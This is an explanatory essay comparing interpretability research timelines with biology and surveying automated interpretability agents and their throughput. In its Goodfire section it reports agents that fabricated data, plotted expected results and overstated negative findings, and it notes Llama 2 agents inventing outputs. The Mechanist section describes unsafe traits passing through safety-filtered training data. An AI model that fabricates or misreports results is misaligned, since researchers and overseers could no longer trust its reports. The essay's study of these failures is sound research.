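# Interpretability agents and effort-based comparisons with biology

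## How can the time biology took tell us how long interpretability will take?

Interpretability is research that explains what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights little by little until the network does its task well, so the engineers end up with a working system but no description of how it works. The language models behind today's chatbots, which take in text and output more text piece by piece, have billions of weights.

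Nobody knows how long it will take to understand AI systems. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose problems inside advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but worried that AI might advance too fast to leave that much time. One way to check forecasts like this is to compare them with biology. Biologists have spent decades studying brains, genomes and cells, which are also complicated systems that nobody designed, and their progress gives at least a rough idea of how long such work takes.

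An effort-based comparison estimates how long a field will take from the labor another field needed, in person-years, corrected for differences in staff and in the speed of experiments. Interpretability agents have made this correction harder. These are language models that use tools to choose, run and interpret experiments on other models, and they supply labor that used to come only from people.

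### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is the basic unit of a network. It combines its inputs and outputs one number, called its activation. Some neurons are easy to interpret. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that activates when a picture contains a car. This neuron takes input from other neurons that detect wheels, and combines wheels in the lower part of the car with other visual signs. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task, like these wheel and car detectors.

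*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks this way, through the connections between neurons. Labor was part of the proposal from the start. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, quotes Olah and colleagues asking their field what would happen if researchers spent "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections."

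Language models turned out to be harder to read. Most of their neurons respond to unrelated words and concepts, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. At any moment, a layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in conversations about other things.

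Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to split a model's activity into many features. It converts the list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from the nonzero entries. Training favors accurate rebuilding with few nonzero entries, which pushes each entry toward a single concept. Anthropic used this method to find a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". According to Amodei, the company found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, which may contain a billion or more concepts.

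A circuit can also connect features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step path to Austin, rather than only a memorized answer: features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" lead to Austin. They also found a shortcut alongside this path.

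### Ablation and activation patching

A feature can be active at the right moment without the network using it, so researchers test whether the network uses it by changing something inside the network and watching the output.

The simplest change is ablation, which switches a part off by setting its activation to zero. In a network that generates pictures, for example, ablating certain neurons removes the trees. But one part may carry several kinds of information, and ablation disturbs all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activity inside the model reflects the landmark, the language of the sentence, and the fact that it states a location.

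Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from a different run of the same network. *PatchLens* (2026), a study on explaining such methods to non-experts, gives an example with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. In the second run, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run but overwrites the activation at one layer and one word position with the saved one. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the activation at that layer and position carried the information about the landmark. If the output doesn't change, the information is elsewhere.

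Researchers usually repeat the test at every layer of the model and for every word of the prompt. With 30 layers and a six-word prompt, that makes 180 small experiments for one question, and a computer can run them without any manual lab work.

### Why the comparison is with biology

Lindsey and colleagues say their work resembles biology because neural networks, unlike most machines, do not come with a plan. In their comparison, a simple training process produces intricate networks, much as the simple process of evolution produced intricate organisms.

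Neuroscience is the closest field to interpretability, since it also tries to explain behavior through the activity of connected neurons. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that both fields learned that looking at neurons one by one often fails to explain what the system does. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the lead author of the circuits proposal, was at first skeptical of the parallel. He wrote in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that he changed his mind because he kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

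The same note draws a parallel with genetics. Genes switch one another on and off in networks, much as neurons excite and inhibit one another, and a single gene can have several unrelated effects, as a single neuron can. Genomics, the study of whole genomes, is also a natural comparison for efforts to list all the parts of a system and then work out what each does. Olah called these analogies speculative. They give a reason to expect similar kinds of difficulty, but that is not enough to expect interpretability to take a similar number of years.

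Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort, because a year in which a thousand people run fast experiments contains far more work than a year in which ten people run slow ones. Amodei dates the early period of this kind of interpretability to 2014–2020, and people have studied the brain for far longer, but that difference alone doesn't show that interpretability has barely begun. Better instruments don't guarantee progress either. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes a decade of major advances in recording brain activity that still left neuroscience without a theory linking computation to intelligent behavior. Biologists mapped the complete wiring of a tiny worm and later a fly, but He and colleagues note that the worm's map was not enough to explain the worm's behavior.

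### Olah's list of advantages

The case for expecting interpretability to go faster comes mainly from a short essay by Olah, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists six advantages over neuroscience.

- Researchers can record every neuron in a network, for as many inputs as they like. The recordings have no noise, small ones are nearly instant, and anyone who forgot something can go back to the same unchanged neurons.
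- All the connections and their weights are known. A wiring diagram of a brain, even a complete one, may not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.
- Many networks reuse the same weights in many places, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain with about 1,000 for all of early vision in InceptionV1.
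- Researchers can build an input from random noise that activates a neuron strongly. Whatever appears in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation, which helps to tell a detector of dog heads from a detector of ears.
- Neurons and single connections are easy to switch off, force on or rewrite. Neuroscientists need elaborate methods to do a small part of this.
- Everyone can study the exact same network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because probes have to come out and animals die.

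Olah adds that the work raises fewer moral worries than animal experiments and needs no approval from an ethics board. Most of the list still holds. An attendee's account of Olah's 2026 talk to neuroscientists, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), also describes language models as easier to study than brains, since one can freeze and reset them and run orders of magnitude more tests than any graduate student could. The advantage that has weakened most is probably the small number of neurons. It came from image networks, and a billion concepts in one language model are far more to study than 1,000 neurons.

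*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on an online forum, argues that better access to a network's internals may make progress only moderately faster than in neuroscience. Its reason is that large networks may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, as a warning. It points to gene editing as a more hopeful case, since long trial and error has given scientists some ability to predict effects from the genetic code alone.

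The Human Brain Project is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. The essay quotes a neuroscientist who called the large simulation "radically premature", and a premature project can fail even if no law of nature rules it out. A commenter named Erik separately objected that, although nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, someone who knew roughly how it works inside could still predict that it will win. Interpretability may need only coarse predictions of this sort. Any estimate of how long the work will take therefore has to account for how much detail people want.

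### The arithmetic of an effort-based comparison

None of these works writes the comparison down as an equation. A deliberately simple version, meant only to show which quantities matter, is:

T = W / (N × r × y)

T is the time in years. W is the number of findings people need to understand the system. N is the number of researchers, r is the number of experiments each completes in a year, and y is the yield, the number of correct, usable findings per experiment. N × r is the field's throughput in experiments per year.

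Suppose a project needs 10,000 findings and has 100 researchers. Each completes 50 experiments a year, and one experiment in ten gives a usable finding. Together they collect 500 findings a year and finish in 20 years, after 2,000 person-years of effort.

Nobody knows W for a brain or for a language model, so the formula cannot give a date by itself. It is more useful as a way to convert a time from biology, because then only the ratios matter:

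T(interpretability) = T(biology) × W ratio ÷ (N ratio × r ratio × y ratio)

Each ratio is the value for interpretability divided by the value for biology. The table works through an example in which the biological project took 50 years. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Interpretability compared with biology | Effect on the time |
|---|---|---|
| W, findings needed | twice as many | × 2 |
| N, researchers | a tenth as many | × 10 |
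| r, experiments per researcher per year | 100 times as many | ÷ 100 |
| y, findings per experiment | half as many | × 2 |

The result is 20 years. If the yield were a tenth of biology's instead of half, the result would be 100 years, even with experiments still running 100 times faster. People excited by a large gain in speed may not notice a low yield that cancels it.

The advantages Olah lists affect different terms. Complete recordings and easy edits raise r, and reused weights lower W. Inputs built from noise should raise y because they rule out wrong explanations early. Exact copies should also raise y, because one team can check and extend another's findings. Olah gives no figures for most of these gains, so his essay supports a faster pace but not an estimate of how much faster.

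W is the hardest term to estimate. He and colleagues borrow three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate them with a cash register. One can explain what the register computes (sums), the procedure it follows (adding digits and carrying), or the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A complete account of the parts needs many more findings than an account of the procedure. The Transmitter describes a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand circuits completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because researchers may have to silence every possible group of neurons. Twenty neurons form about a million groups, and forty form about a trillion. Real networks may require far fewer interventions than the worst case, but no improvement in r could keep up with exponential growth.

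Yield is uncertain for more ordinary reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda show how a correctly executed patching experiment can mislead. Restoring two components one at a time has no effect if the network needs both to give the right answer, and breaking them one at a time has no effect if either is enough. In both cases, the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither component matters. Some networks also have backup components that take over when researchers disable the main one. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the main component looked less than a third as important as it was.

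There are few measurements of yield in either field. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is useful, but it rests on their own judgment of what is satisfying, and each prompt took more than one experiment. In biology, Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, writes that there is little empirical evidence that the field's common analysis tools quickly find what researchers are looking for. Both yields in the conversion's y ratio are therefore guesses.

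### The person-year as a unit

Multiplying both sides of the formula by N gives N × T = W / (r × y), where N × T is the effort in person-years. Using biology's figure for interpretability tacitly assumes that a person-year produces about the same amount of research at the start of a project as at the end, and from the thousandth researcher as from the tenth.

A forecaster can easily handle changes in staff (N) by adding up N × r × y year by year until the total reaches W. Changes in what a person can do are harder to handle because they alter r and y during the project, and the forecaster has to guess them in advance.

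The amount of work done in a person-year of biology is changing too. The Transmitter's *The big picture*, a series in which neuroscientists discuss their field, reports that AI coding tools let researchers specify a neuroscience model in hours instead of months. The gain for a whole project is smaller, because researchers still have to collect data and test the model against it. But a person-year of theoretical neuroscience in 2026 is different from one in 2016, and a comparison that treats them as equal starts with the wrong figure for biology.

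### Four tests of understanding

The formula counts findings, so it needs a rule for what a finding is. Counting experiments isn't enough, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with an old computer chip, the MOS 6502. They had its complete wiring and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor while the chip ran three video games. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as addition, that the game happens to need, so it would be wrong to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The experiments were complete and free of noise, but they brought the researchers hardly any closer to the explanation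 that engineering students learn from a textbook.

The chip is a useful test case because researchers could check their conclusions against the right answer, which is almost never possible in biology. But a chip differs from a brain or a language model, and its designers never had to make it understandable to neuroscientists.

Counting labels has a similar weakness. A short description of a feature can be too broad or wrong, so a list of 30 million features with descriptions may contain less knowledge than it seems to. Lindsey and colleagues call the labels on their own features very rough.

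A better rule is based on what knowledge lets people do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition and the other work above suggest four tests.

The most basic test is whether an explanation predicts behavior that nobody has yet observed. Someone who claims to know how a model finds a state's capital should be able to predict its output for cities that were not in the original study, including its wrong answers. But prediction alone can mislead. The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can also cause involuntary movements and headaches. A program could predict from a patient's headaches that the drug is working, although curing the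 headaches would not change the Parkinson's symptoms.

An explanation should therefore also predict the effect of an intervention. In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues reasoned that if the model identified Texas as a step toward answering "Austin", replacing Texas with California should change the answer to California's capital. They suppressed the Texas features, activated California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a strong test because the explanation came before the experiment and could have failed. The researchers also warn that some of the effects they measure inside the network follow automatically from how they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the final output.

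An explanation built by patching between a few prompts may also fail on new ones, just as the supposed Donkey Kong transistor would explain little about a fourth game. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching reveals only what differs between the chosen prompts. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can find the parts that distinguish the two leaders, but it will miss any part that works the same way for both, such as one that makes the answer a country.

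The remaining test is whether the explanation helps with a practical task, such as correcting a fault or controlling a behavior more precisely. Yuri Lazebnik raised a version of this test for biology in 2002, when he asked whether a biologist could fix a broken radio. Amodei describes an equivalent for language models, in which one team put a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, but only some of them made good use of interpretability tools. A fair version of this test needs a comparison group that works without those tools, since a team may find the flaw just by talking to the model.

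## How do interpretability agents work, and how much work can they do?

Language models took on more interpretability work in three steps. In early 2023, they labeled neurons using ready-made examples. Later that year, researchers began letting them choose their own experiments. By 2025 and 2026, some systems carried out most of a research project, from the first hypothesis to the written result.

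### Labels from examples

To label a neuron by hand, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. This is slow in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to automate this. For each neuron, GPT-4 read some texts together with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how closely these predictions matched the actual activations.

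The result is a one-shot explanation, which the model writes in a single pass from data that someone else selected, without running its own experiments. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. A little over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

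A good score also did not show whether the neuron affected the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a follow-up also published in 2023, treated each explanation as a claim to test. It reports high error rates even for the most confident explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanation of a neuron scored higher when the model thought of possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised the explanation.

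### Agents that choose their own experiments

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let the language model pick all of its own inputs. FIND is a collection of more than 2,000 small test functions whose rules the researchers know. One function, for example, gives the capital of any country outside South America. Others imitate a neuron by returning a number near 1 for words related to some concept and near 0 for the rest. The agent can't see a function's rule and can only try inputs and look at the outputs.

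In one run, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six ordinary words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. Its second set included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (almost 0). It guessed that the concept was related to transport and tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost 0). The last set added "motorcycle" (0.95) and "helicopter" (almost 0). After testing 25 words in four rounds, GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This answer is slightly too broad because it includes trains, and GPT-4 didn't account for the low score for "train".

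GPT-4 averaged 4.1 rounds per function. The weaker Llama 2 models averaged 1.4 and often invented outputs without running the function. The best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

Agents sometimes did worse when they chose their own experiments. On the functions that imitate neurons, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time when it tested words it chose itself and 89% of the time when it read ten ready-made examples. The agents tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which rarely matched a narrow concept such as *The New York Times*. On functions that encode facts, GPT-4 did best when it started from examples and then ran its own tests, succeeding 92% of the time, compared with 74% for examples alone and 78% for tests alone.

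*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) combined the two from the start and moved from test functions to real image networks. Its agent, MAIA, can look up the pictures that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures, and edit existing ones. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron whose top pictures showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations and made pictures to test each one. Adding a bow tie to a face increased the activation. Looking at more of the original pictures could not have separated these explanations, because chins and neckties appear in them together.

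MAIA also sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis and sometimes drew conclusions from very little evidence, faults that recur in later agents. Later work still uses its design. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), keeps MAIA's interface but can reuse results from its earlier experiments, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent 25 rounds per concept before telling it to conclude.

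### One loop, step by step

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a more formal version of this process for language models. Its system, InterpAgent, has one agent that explains features, another that searches for them, and a supervisor that passes requests to either one. The explaining agent works as follows.

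1. It starts with one or more hypotheses about what activates a feature. These can come from the user, from an existing label, or from the texts that activate the feature most.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and records the activations.
3. It gives each hypothesis seven scores, ranks the hypotheses on each score, and averages the ranks.
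4. It looks at the weakest scores and writes a revised hypothesis that addresses them.
5. It repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, often four or five. It can stop sooner if the best hypothesis stays the same, its average rank barely improves, and new control prompts turn up no more counterexamples.

For the detection score, one of the seven, a language model reads the hypothesis and a shuffled set of texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. A low score suggests that the hypothesis is too broad. For the fuzzing score, the model judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. Two more scores come from a language model's ratings of how well the hypothesis fits the texts, and another comes from a program that compares their meanings.

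The last two scores are statistics on the activations themselves. A t-test checks whether the difference in activations between the two groups of prompts could easily be due to chance. Cohen's d gives the size of that difference in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 count as large.

Other agents use similar loops. For example, the one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) writes three to five hypotheses per round. InterpAgent can also change a feature's activation and watch the output, but by default this test doesn't count toward the ranking. Its explanations therefore mainly describe what activates a feature rather than how the feature affects the output.

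### A feature from first guess to final explanation

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando publish the full record for one SAE feature in Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google. The table gives the hypotheses in shortened form. A lower average rank is better.

| Version | Hypothesis | Average rank | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label | Knowledge and understanding, especially of technology and troubleshooting | 4.07 | 0.00 |
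| Revision 1 | Colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| Revision 2 | Informal French, particularly about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| Revision 3 | Informal French, with a focus on technology and troubleshooting | 3.50 | −0.72 |
| Revision 4 | Informal French, with a focus on technology | 3.21 | 1.39 |

The first label, a one-shot explanation, missed that the texts were in French. The agent corrected this in its first revision and ranked the second revision highest. It also concluded that the feature has a single meaning. For another feature, it could not choose between two interpretations (code and equations, or scientific terms), so it reported both.

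The French example also shows how noisy the scores are. Revision 3 has almost the same meaning as revision 1, but its Cohen's d is negative, which means that the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. This is probably because a few dozen prompts are too few for a stable result. Every revision kept the first label's reference to technology, so none of the scores shows whether informal French about cooking would activate the feature just as well.

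Across many features, a revision ranked first, ahead of the original label, 64% of the time when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present this as a consistent improvement, but the figures are weak evidence for one, because a random ranking of four revisions and one original label would put a revision first 80% of the time. The loop can clearly repair a bad label, as it did with the French feature, but how often it does so remains uncertain.

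### Searching for features

The second loop starts with groups of prompts from the user, such as 500 prompts in each of several languages, rather than with a feature to explain. The searching agent records how strongly every feature responds to every prompt, and groups prompts with similar activity. It then tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. With thousands of features, some will pass this test by chance, so the agent corrects for the number of tests and discards small differences. A language model then screens the remaining candidates.

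For five language families, the statistical search returned 8,353 candidates, and the screening kept 69, or less than 1%. That yield is low, but each candidate takes little effort to produce.

One causal check tested a feature for Spanish. The unmodified model continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. When researchers amplified the feature, the name changed to Carlos and the university to one in Costa Rica.

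Agents that search more do not reliably get better results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten recent agents to find the feature that best represents a given concept among 131,072 candidates. Kimi K3 scored highest overall, testing an average of 32 features with 39 texts. Claude Opus 5 tested 80 features with 78 texts and scored almost the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about four times as many calls to its search tool as Kimi K3 and scored lower than both. All ten agents scored below the expert baseline. Tan and colleagues attribute success mainly to well-chosen counterexamples and careful reading of the results.

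### Daily use at Goodfire

Explaining a feature is one part of a research project, which also involves choosing a question and a method, writing the code, and deciding whether to believe the result. In *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes several months of using agents for this broader work.

The company's main lesson was to give its agent, Scribe, a Jupyter notebook, a document that runs code in small blocks and keeps the results in memory between them. Most coding agents at the time wrote and ran a complete script. If the script spent several minutes loading a large model and then hit a trivial error, the agent had to start again. In a notebook, the agent can fix just the block that failed. The notebook also keeps the code, figures and notes in one file, which makes the experiment easier for a person to check.

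In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and told it only to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe picked out a feature that activates on the genes for ribosomal RNA (rRNA), which cells use to build proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2.

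The answer was known, so the rediscovery is a useful test of whether an agent can find something real from a vague request. But the paper was already public, and Goodfire doesn't discuss whether the language model behind Scribe had seen it in training.

The post also describes the agents' failures. When they hit a bug or a blocked download, agents sometimes made up data and plotted the result they expected. They also described negative results too favorably. One agent called an F1 score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, "meaningful signal". And they accepted implausibly good results, such as 100% accuracy caused by a coding error.

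Coding agents can run a test suite to check whether their code works, but a research result has no such test. Goodfire partly addresses this by having a second agent criticize the first agent's work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4.

One advantage of agents is that they can run many experiments at once. Having several agents study the same question is less wasteful than having several programmers write the same function, because the agents may try different approaches, and agreement between them is a kind of replication. This replication is weaker than replication by separate laboratories if the agents all run on the same language model, since they may make the same mistakes. Goodfire also found that agents produced experiments faster than people could check them.

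These observations come from models more than a year old, and Goodfire expected many of the faults to fade as models improved. The company has since started selling a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

### Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of hypothesis. The system, released in August 2026, takes a topic from the user and passes the work through four agents.

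The first agent proposes hypotheses using a literature graph, a database that links about 13,000 studies and blog posts on how AI models work. The entries have tags for the part of the model, the application and the method, so the agent can look for combinations that few people have studied. A second database covers 43 million papers in 26 fields, so the agent can also borrow ideas from psychology or neuroscience.

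The second agent designs and runs the experiments, using a library of 32 methods in eleven families. The families include ablation and patching, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, and probing, which trains a small program to read a property from a model's activations. Each method comes with working code and notes on how it tends to fail.

A third agent checks that the reported results come from experiments that actually ran and tests whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, data or models. If they don't, a fourth agent sends the project back for a new hypothesis or a new experiment.

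Wang and colleagues report four case studies. The first concerns subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. Earlier research showed that a model trained on number sequences from an owl-loving model comes to prefer owls. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that passed a safety filter, and trained a "student" model on those. The student then chose unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions with pictures, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a student of a normal teacher.

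This result would worry anyone who relies on filters to clean training data, but how much it should worry them depends on how good the filter was. Wang and colleagues also describe the experiment inconsistently, naming Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher in the main text and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because the standard version of the experiment needs a teacher and a student that come from the same original model. They found a similar effect with pictures of fruit. A student whose teacher favored bananas drew them 25.6% of the time, up from 2.5%, although its training pictures contained none.

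The second case study is closest to the circuit research that people do by hand. A model may correctly state that the 2026 World Cup final takes place in New Jersey, but make mistakes when a prompt adds that James believes it is in Los Angeles. Mechanist looked for the attention heads involved, the components that carry information from one word to another. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about what James believes from 86% to 34%. With the same kind of prompt, switching off three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 78% to 21%. Switching off random heads had little effect.

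Wang and colleagues call this a theory of belief, but the separation is less clean in the larger Pythia-2.8B, where the ability to stick to the facts involves about 25 attention heads.

The third study used these heads to improve the answers. A small program recognized the type of question and amplified the matching heads, which raised accuracy in Pythia-1B by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points from a hint in the prompt. Amplifying the heads helped most in Pythia-410M, where accuracy rose by 15.3 points, but this was the one model in the family where Mechanist had failed to locate the heads cleanly. That makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to understanding the mechanism.

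In the fourth study, Mechanist searched existing descriptions of Evo 2's features and amplified a feature for alpha helices, a common spiral shape in proteins. This raised the predicted share of alpha helices in the resulting proteins from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature made no difference.

The agents' share of the discovery differs across the four studies. The study of subliminal learning extends a known effect to a new setting, and the protein study applies a known technique to features that already had labels. The belief study required more original work. In all four, people set the goal, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping people involved to make the findings more reliable.

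Mechanist was also given the central claims of 16 papers, without the papers themselves, to test how well it carries out experiments. Three human experts graded its design, execution, analysis and use of data, and it scored between 83% and 92% on each. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower, partly because it sometimes replaced the method needed to test a claim with a more familiar one. The grades measure how sound the experiments were, not the share of claims that Mechanist confirmed.

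### Reported throughput

The table lists what these sources report about the amount of work. "Not reported" means the source gives no figure in its main text or in a published cost analysis.

| Source | Parts or projects covered | Experiments on each | Time for each | Cost of each | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 307,200 neurons | None beyond scoring | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
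| Schwettmann and colleagues | Over 2,000 test functions | 4.1 rounds on average (GPT-4) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | 60 to 1,600 features, depending on the language model | 24 prompts per hypothesis, up to five hypotheses | 176 seconds | $0.006 | Not reported |
| Tan and colleagues | 20 concepts | 33 to 115 texts and 14 to 80 features tested | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
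| Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 case studies and 16 reproductions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Only Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give a time and a cost. They measured both on 26 features with GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model. The loop called the language model 13 times per feature and cost 34 times as much as a one-shot explanation. That was still very cheap, and they estimate that the loop would cost about 12 cents per feature with the much stronger GPT-5.4.

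Explaining the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one of its models would cost about $180,000 at $0.006 per feature, not counting the cost of running that model. The work would take a single agent 167 years, or a thousand agents working in parallel two months. There are no comparable figures for whole research projects, because neither Goodfire nor Wang and colleagues report how long their agents ran or what they cost.

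The column for human hours is empty, although it matters most for an estimate in person-years. The closest substitute is Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's comparison with earlier work on a small model trained on computer code. Researchers had traced by hand how the model closes quotation marks and identified four important neurons. InterpAgent found two of the four. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, this reduced about one researcher-day of analysis to less than two minutes.

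Taken literally, that is a speedup of more than 200 times, assuming an eight-hour day. But the agent had a lot of help. Its prompts were already sorted into groups that included single and double quotation marks, and the two minutes don't include the time people spent setting this up. The agent missed one neuron because it responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and another because the agent measured activity at a different point in the network. The researchers also worked out how the neurons act together to close a quotation, which the agent did not attempt.

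## What happens to the comparison when agents supply the labor?

As an invented example of an effort-based comparison, suppose a biology project took 1,000 person-years. A forecaster assumes that a similar interpretability project needs as many findings, that each experiment is equally likely to produce one, and that experiments run 100 times faster. The interpretability project should then take 10 person-years, or about ten weeks for fifty researchers.

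If 5,000 agents replaced the researchers, and each counted as one researcher, ten person-years of work would take about 17 hours. With a million agents, it would take about five minutes.

The division is correct, but the answer is useless as a forecast. An estimate of "ten weeks" could turn out false, because the forecaster can count the researchers and knows roughly what they can do. "Under a day" gives no earliest date, because anyone can shorten it by assuming more agents, and no latest date, because the agents may never produce some of the findings the project needs.

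The calculation also assumes that the work splits into thousands of independent parts. If the project includes 500 one-hour experiments that each depend on the result of the previous one, it takes at least 500 hours, or about three weeks, with any number of agents.

The argument that the comparison fails depends on three changes, which affect different terms of the formula: people can get labor from computing power, running more experiments may lower the yield, and an hour of an agent's work has no fixed value in human hours.

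### Labor without a ceiling

When researchers are human, a forecaster can put a limit on N, the number of researchers. People take years to train, so a field of 50 researchers that grows by 20% a year needs about 25 years to reach 5,000. Copying an agent requires no further training, so the number of agents at work depends on how much computing power someone is willing to pay for.

That number is still finite. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan points out that interpretability experiments are not free and suggests that spending computing resources more carefully could speed up discoveries. But a budget is a different kind of limit from a shortage of trained people, because a company can multiply its budget by ten in a single decision. We can't predict from the history of biology whether a company will do that.

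### More experiments with a lower yield

If agents run 1,000 times as many experiments but the yield per experiment falls to a hundredth, the number of findings grows only tenfold. This could easily happen, because researchers who can run only a few experiments choose the most promising ones.

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. Their test detects 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, so they get 16 correct findings and 4 wrong ones. Agents then test 100,000 hypotheses, but only 200 are true, because good ideas are scarcer than experiments. The same test now gives 160 correct findings and 4,990 wrong ones.

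The agents found ten times as much as the researchers, but only 3% of the agents' results were correct, compared with 80% of the researchers'. If nobody can tell which 160 of the agents' results are correct, the findings aren't usable, and the real yield is even lower. Chenhao Tan says that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting agents' work.

The numbers in this example are also invented. Yield doesn't have to fall, since agents could get better at choosing hypotheses or use stricter tests. The example shows only that a forecaster can't assume a yield measured on a few carefully chosen experiments will hold for a very large number of experiments that take little effort to run.

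### METR's time horizon

The remaining problem is the assumption that one agent equals one researcher. InterpAgent's two-minute search for the quotation-mark neurons covered only part of what people had worked out by hand, so a conversion rate between agent and human effort based on that part would be misleading for the rest.

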